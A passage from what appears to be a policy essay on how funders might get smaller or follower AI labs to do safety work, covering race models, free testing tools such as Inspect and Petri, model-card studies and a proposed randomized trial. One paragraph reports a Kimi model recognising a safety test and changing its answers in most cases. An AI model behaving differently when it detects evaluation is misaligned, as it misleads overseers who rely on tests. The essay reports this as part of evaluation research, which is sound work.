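Firm 3 would gain 100 from the work but has only a third of the money it needs. A grant or loan of 200 would cover the shortfall, and the firm could pay up to 100 in interest without ending up worse off. Firm 3 is the only one of the three that can't afford the work, and the only one whose behavior an unconditional cash gift could change.

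A funder can't see these numbers, and every firm has a reason to describe itself as Firm 3. Firm 2 could accept a grant for safety work and spend it on training. Paying the testers directly would make that harder.

### When a subsidy makes a race more dangerous

Help for one developer also affects its rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied this with a mathematical model of developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. If it puts x into performance and y into safety, it achieves

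p = b·x^β and s = a·y^α / p^θ.

Here p is performance and s is safety, measured as the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance of no disaster. a and b measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves the results. θ (theta) measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

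A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance. The winner gets a prize and the others get nothing, but if a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

Suppose cheaper computing leads every developer to buy twice as much for both purposes. Safety then changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half, a developer that started with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster would have about a 91.5 percent chance if θ is 0.5, but only 88.3 percent if θ is 1.5. When Jensen and colleagues let identical developers choose how to split their computing, they also found that cheaper computing made a disaster less likely only if θ was below α/β. Above that ratio, the danger grew faster than the extra safety work could offset it.

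They also halved the price of computing for just one of two unequal developers, which is closer to a follower lab's situation. When θ was fairly high, helping the less productive developer was worse for safety than helping the leader, because the two became more evenly matched and cut corners to get ahead. When θ was higher still, helping neither was best. But when θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the less productive one was better, since it would otherwise have neglected safety to keep up.

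In many versions of the model, a subsidy did more good when it went to the developer that worried less about a disaster, because that developer could then race a little less hard and its more careful rival didn't cut many corners in response. A very large subsidy to either developer made a disaster almost impossible, because the other could no longer compete. This last result assumes that the prize is fixed, so the subsidised developer gains nothing by going faster once it is sure to win.

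Jensen and colleagues computed these results for many sets of parameter values but didn't prove them in general. The developers in their model choose only once, know everything about one another and can't drop out. The winner also takes everything, which poorly fits a lab that can stay in business while three months behind the leader.

For smaller developers, the most important assumption is that they can spend the subsidy on performance. They can do this with cheap chips or unrestricted cloud credits. A free safety test is more like an increase in *a*, which the main results don't cover. Jensen and colleagues left discounts given in return for promising a certain level of safety to future work.

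Later research gives other reasons to be careful about helping more developers compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work finding that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pause while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Each firm may race because the other does, even if that knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Free methods could make such a race safer without ending it.

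In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a simple race in which they repeatedly chose between a safe step and an unsafe one. The unsafe step was 50 percent longer and paid more, but it added to the participant's own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that participants would play more safely when that risk could reach 90 percent than when it could reach only 60 percent, but they found no difference.

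In an unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Participants in a game aren't AI companies, but if follower labs react the same way, a rival's latest release may influence their safety work more than the price of a test does.

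### Does outside work replace a company's own?

Another objection is that free safety work mostly saves companies money. A company already has commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing failures, so it spends on safety until another dollar would earn as much if spent on making the model more capable. If outsiders then do $1 million of the same work for free, the company can cut its own safety spending by $1 million and put the money into capability. Small public failures also push companies and governments to take risks seriously, so outside work that prevents these failures may reduce that pressure. People who accept this argument would rather fund research with no commercial value or campaign for laws.

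*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market where this replacement can be complete. One company provides a model, and several competing businesses build products on it. Each business wants a certain total amount of safety training, K, because its product's mistakes can damage its reputation, for example if a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. If the provider supplies an amount N that is as useful to the business as its own safety training, the business adds only K − N, or nothing if N is larger than K.

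Suppose K is 100. If the provider supplies 30, the business adds 70, and if the provider supplies 60, the business adds 40. The total is 100 either way. Outside help raises the total only after the business has stopped paying for its own safety training.

Cheaper methods have a different effect in the same model, because they raise K itself. In a simple version, accidents cost the business v/K and the safety training costs c × K, where c is the price of one unit. The business spends least overall when

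K = √(v/c).

If the price of safety training falls by half, the company buys 41 percent more of it and spends 29 percent less on it. The company therefore keeps part of the savings and puts the rest into more training. Doubling the cost of accidents through fines would also raise the amount of training by 41 percent, but the company would then spend 41 percent more on it.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the non-profit Redwood Research, makes a similar distinction between better safety technology, which gives more safety for the same loss of usefulness, and a bigger safety budget, which means the developer accepts a greater loss. Suppose a lab is willing to give up 2 points of reasoning accuracy. SafeChain, which lowered one model's accuracy by 7 points, would exceed that limit. The 1,000 examples in STAR-1 lowered the accuracy of five other models by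 an average of 1.1 points, so the lab could use them without increasing its safety budget.

Free or subsidized methods work only if the lab wants the safest result its budget can buy. Redwood Research warns that a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose the cheapest way to satisfy them. Such a lab might ignore an excellent free biology test and pay for a much less useful certificate that a large customer recognises.

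Free methods also can't replace a company's own safety work unless it had planned to do some. Most of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis reviewed came with no safety disclosure. Some of those developers may have tested privately, but many probably had little work that outsiders could replace. Replacement is more likely for moderation tools, which companies build anyway to keep paying customers. Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents that could drive customers away, but it leaves out catastrophic risks, which a company may have no commercial reason to spend anything on.

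Tsoy also found that a model provider may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. The customers would be better off as a group if they paid the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. An open-weight lab that charges nothing for downloads would presumably have even less reason to spend on safety. A subsidy to that lab could help every business that builds on its model.

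### Who uses the tools that are already free

Developers can already get screening software for free. Since 2023, Meta has given away Llama Guard, a model that checks requests and answers for harmful content. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies rules that the operator writes. The non-profit ROOST distributes other free tools for moderating online services.

Download counts for these tools don't show whether a follower lab uses one in its own service. DeepSeek and Mistral both built their own filters, so the price of screening software was probably not a serious obstacle for them. A small company that hosts someone else's model has more to gain from a free filter, if it wants one.

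Free testing software is a better case for comparing the explanations, because L is close to zero for tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has given away Inspect, a program for running tests on models, since 2024. The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one of the developers it compared ran its hacking tests on Inspect, using two public sets of questions and tasks. But the July edition found no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1, compared with at least ten for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Inspect can run such tests, but a developer still needs the questions and people who understand the answers.

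Anthropic designed Petri, which it released in October 2025, to automate much of the work of testing a model's behavior. Researchers who do this by hand have to build realistic situations, run the model in them and read long transcripts. With Petri, a developer supplies short descriptions of what to look for. One AI model then plays out the situations with the model under test, and another scores the results for problems such as deception. The developer still has to pay for the computing.

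Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it names the AI Security Institute as an outside user. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* also mentions a joint project with OpenAI. These organizations are some of the best-funded safety testers in the world, and neither account mentions a follower lab. Follower labs might use Petri without saying so, or they might distrust a test designed by a competitor. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also maintains Inspect, partly so that people would see the results as neutral.

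Outsiders have tested the followers' models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, ran a version of an Anthropic test on models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and changed its answers in 60 percent of cases, so even a free, well-designed test may give a misleading result. Anzen Research, a little-known group, used Inspect to audit Kimi K3.

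When CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, it found hacking ability similar to that of a Claude model from February 2026. It also noted that Zhipu had published no hacking test results of its own for GLM-5.2. Zhipu evidently knew how to run such a test, because it had published a score on a public one for GLM-5. It may have tested GLM-5.2 too and kept the result private. Either way, another free test would probably have made no difference.

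### Forty minutes to describe a model's risks

A developer that publishes a model on Hugging Face can describe the model's limitations and risks on a page called a model card. Doing so costs almost nothing and requires no computer chips or biologists. If cost were the main reason developers leave out safety information, nearly every card should include it.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted how many model cards had a section on limitations, and *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) looked for any mention of risks. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract information from models with more than 100 downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the most popular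 open-weight models.

| Study | What it covered | Share with safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | 17.4% had a limitations section |
| Rao and colleagues | About 450,000 cards, July 2024 | 14% mentioned risks |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | 9.8% had an entry on safety risks |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, January 2026 | 75.2% had safety-specific fields |

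The studies define safety information differently, so the figures don't show a trend. Popular models do better, but only 39 percent of the 100 most popular cards in Liang and colleagues' study had a limitations section.

For a study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no description, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared the models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one group of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 percent after the new cards appeared, while the comparison models showed no clear change. In the other group, of 26 models, the cards made no difference, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

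So C was 40 minutes of an expert's time and L was zero or negative, yet most developers hadn't done the work. Neither lack of money nor fear of losing users explains this well. The developers probably saw no benefit in the work or never thought about it. Many of them were hobbyists sharing small experiments, and a model card for a model that sorts film reviews may not need much about risks.

Developers readily copy risk descriptions that are free to use, but the copied text may not mean much. Rao and colleagues found that 96 percent of the model cards that mentioned risks used text copied from a set of 2,672 cards, so only about 0.6 percent of all the cards had an original description of risks. Copying makes sense when someone slightly alters a model and its risks stay the same. But further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the copied description may be wrong.

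Rao and colleagues built a free tool that drafts a report on a model's risks from existing model cards and reports of real incidents. In a trial with 50 developers, 74 percent preferred its report to an ordinary model card when they had to argue for using a model in hiring. The trial shows that developers like reading such reports, but it doesn't show whether they would publish them.

Software that fills in a model card section automatically may achieve more. In Liang and colleagues' study, 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and the program that trained the model had automatically added about 85 percent of those sections. Hugging Face could similarly run a short standard safety test on every new model and add the score to the model's card. Developers who had never thought about safety would then have a result without doing anything, though those who wanted a permissive model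 could ignore the score or even advertise a low one.

Among the 500 most popular models, what a model card says about safety depends mainly on who made the model. Chae and colleagues found that Meta's and Google's cards mention safety often, while Alibaba's Qwen cards mention it much less. They found almost no connection between a model's popularity and how much its card said about safety and related issues. Alibaba could easily afford to add a few paragraphs, so here too the company's habits seem to matter more than its budget.

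### What each kind of support would change

Free methods, paid testing, conditional payments, purchasing rules and liability affect different parts of the rule. They would affect the three invented firms as follows, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Design | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free methods | Does the work | Doesn't strengthen refusals | Does the work |
| Paid outside testing | Accepts the test | May accept the test but leaves refusals alone | Accepts the test |
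| Cash without conditions | No change | No change | Does the work if it receives 200 |
| Payment on completion | Needs 100 | Needs 450 | Needs 200 of it in advance |
| Purchasing rule | Needs 100 in extra profit | Needs 450 in extra profit | Still lacks cash |
| Liability | Needs an expected penalty of 100 | Needs an expected penalty of 450 | Still lacks cash |

Free methods are the obvious place to start, because one dataset or test can serve every developer. They are enough to change the behavior of Firms 1 and 3, so fewer firms need to be paid. They also make the other designs cheaper. For example, they reduce the payment needed to persuade Firm 2 from 450 to 250.

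**Paid outside testing** suits work that downloadable tools can't do, such as having biologists question a model. Its results are also more believable than those of a company's own tests. But the British and American government tests of Kimi K3 didn't delay its release, although they may have influenced Moonshot's later decision to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking.

**Conditional payments** can change the behavior of a firm that expects to lose customers, but the funder has to decide what counts as safety work. This is hardest with credits for computing power. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, and that some research does both. A lab could then use a safety credit to speed up the race that worries Jensen and colleagues. A credit that pays only for running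 a named test on a finished model would be easier to check.

Generous offers also waste money on firms that need less. If a funder offered all three firms $450,000, Firm 1 would receive more than four times what it needed. The funder could give away the methods first, then lend money, and pay only the firms that still hadn't acted. But some firms would wait for the payment once they learned of the plan.

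Purchasing rules cost almost nothing for a government that already buys AI services. A ministry could refuse to buy any model without published results from an independent test. This would matter to Mistral, which sells to ministries and banks, but not to a hobbyist who sells nothing. Developers will do only what the rule requires, so a vague rule would produce the kind of cheap certificate that Redwood Research worries about.

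**Liability** can raise G even for a firm whose customers don't care about safety. But penalties have to be larger when courts or regulators catch few violations. If they caught one in ten, a penalty would have to be $4.5 million to change Firm 2's decision. A company with $1 million can't pay that, so the threat would affect it less. Liability could also discourage testing if a bad result became evidence against the developer, unless the law treated failing to test as negligence.

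A regulator can also set a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below what businesses already do changes nothing, and a higher one makes them do more. If the minimum is too high, businesses may stop using AI models or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rule perfectly, but they couldn't do that with a modifier who publishes under a false name.

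None of these designs does much to influence hobbyists who object on principle to models refusing requests, though such hobbyists might still accept a free test of their models for dangerous abilities.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn much more by offering help to randomly chosen developers. A developer that accepts free testing may already care more about safety than one that declines, so researchers can learn little about the effect of the offer by comparing the two. Random selection would make the developers that are offered help similar at the start to those that aren't.

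A trial could divide developers into four groups. The first would receive no offer, and the second would receive unconditional cash equal to the cost of a test. The third would receive free testing, a private report and training data for fixing common problems. The fourth would receive the same help, plus a payment for publishing the report and correcting serious faults. Researchers would record which developers accept the offer, which publish the report and which change their models.

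| Explanation | Cash alone | Free testing and data | Added payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can't afford the work | More testing | Most accept, publish and fix faults | Little further effect |
| The developer fears losing users | Little effect | Many accept, but few make the model stricter | Many more fix faults |
| The developer thinks the work is pointless | Little effect | Many decline, and a surprising result persuades some | Some comply until the payments stop |
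| The developer never thought about it | Little effect | Many accept and some fix faults | Some further effect |

Acceptance alone would be weak evidence, as the orchestra problem suggests, because developers risk very little by taking a free test unless the results are published. ChinAI reports that most results from tests by the Chinese state institute CAICT are anonymous, even though the institute found serious risks in some models. The trial's organizers could promise anonymity to half of the developers they offer to test. If many more developers in that half accepted than in the other, fear of bad publicity would be part of the reason developers avoid tests.

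Researchers should also test the next model from every developer, including developers who declined the offer or never received one. They could test open-weight models without permission. The results would show whether the help had lasting effects and whether developers had fixed only the faults in the report. To avoid the selection problem, researchers would have to compare all developers who received an offer, including those who declined it, with all who didn't receive one.

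If 10 percent of developers without an offer publish a safety test and the researchers expect free testing to raise that to 30 percent, the trial would need about 62 developers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each test cost $500,000, testing one group would cost $31 million, so most developers would have to get automated tests and only a few could get expert ones.

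There are more than enough modifiers for this, since 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an uncensored model. There are also many start-ups that build on other companies' models. But there aren't 248 follower labs, and results from hobbyists may not apply to DeepSeek. With a dozen follower labs, researchers could randomly choose six to receive the offer this year and make it to the other six next year. They could then see whether the labs became more careful after the offer or after some other event, such as a rival's release. With so few labs, researchers could detect only a large effect.
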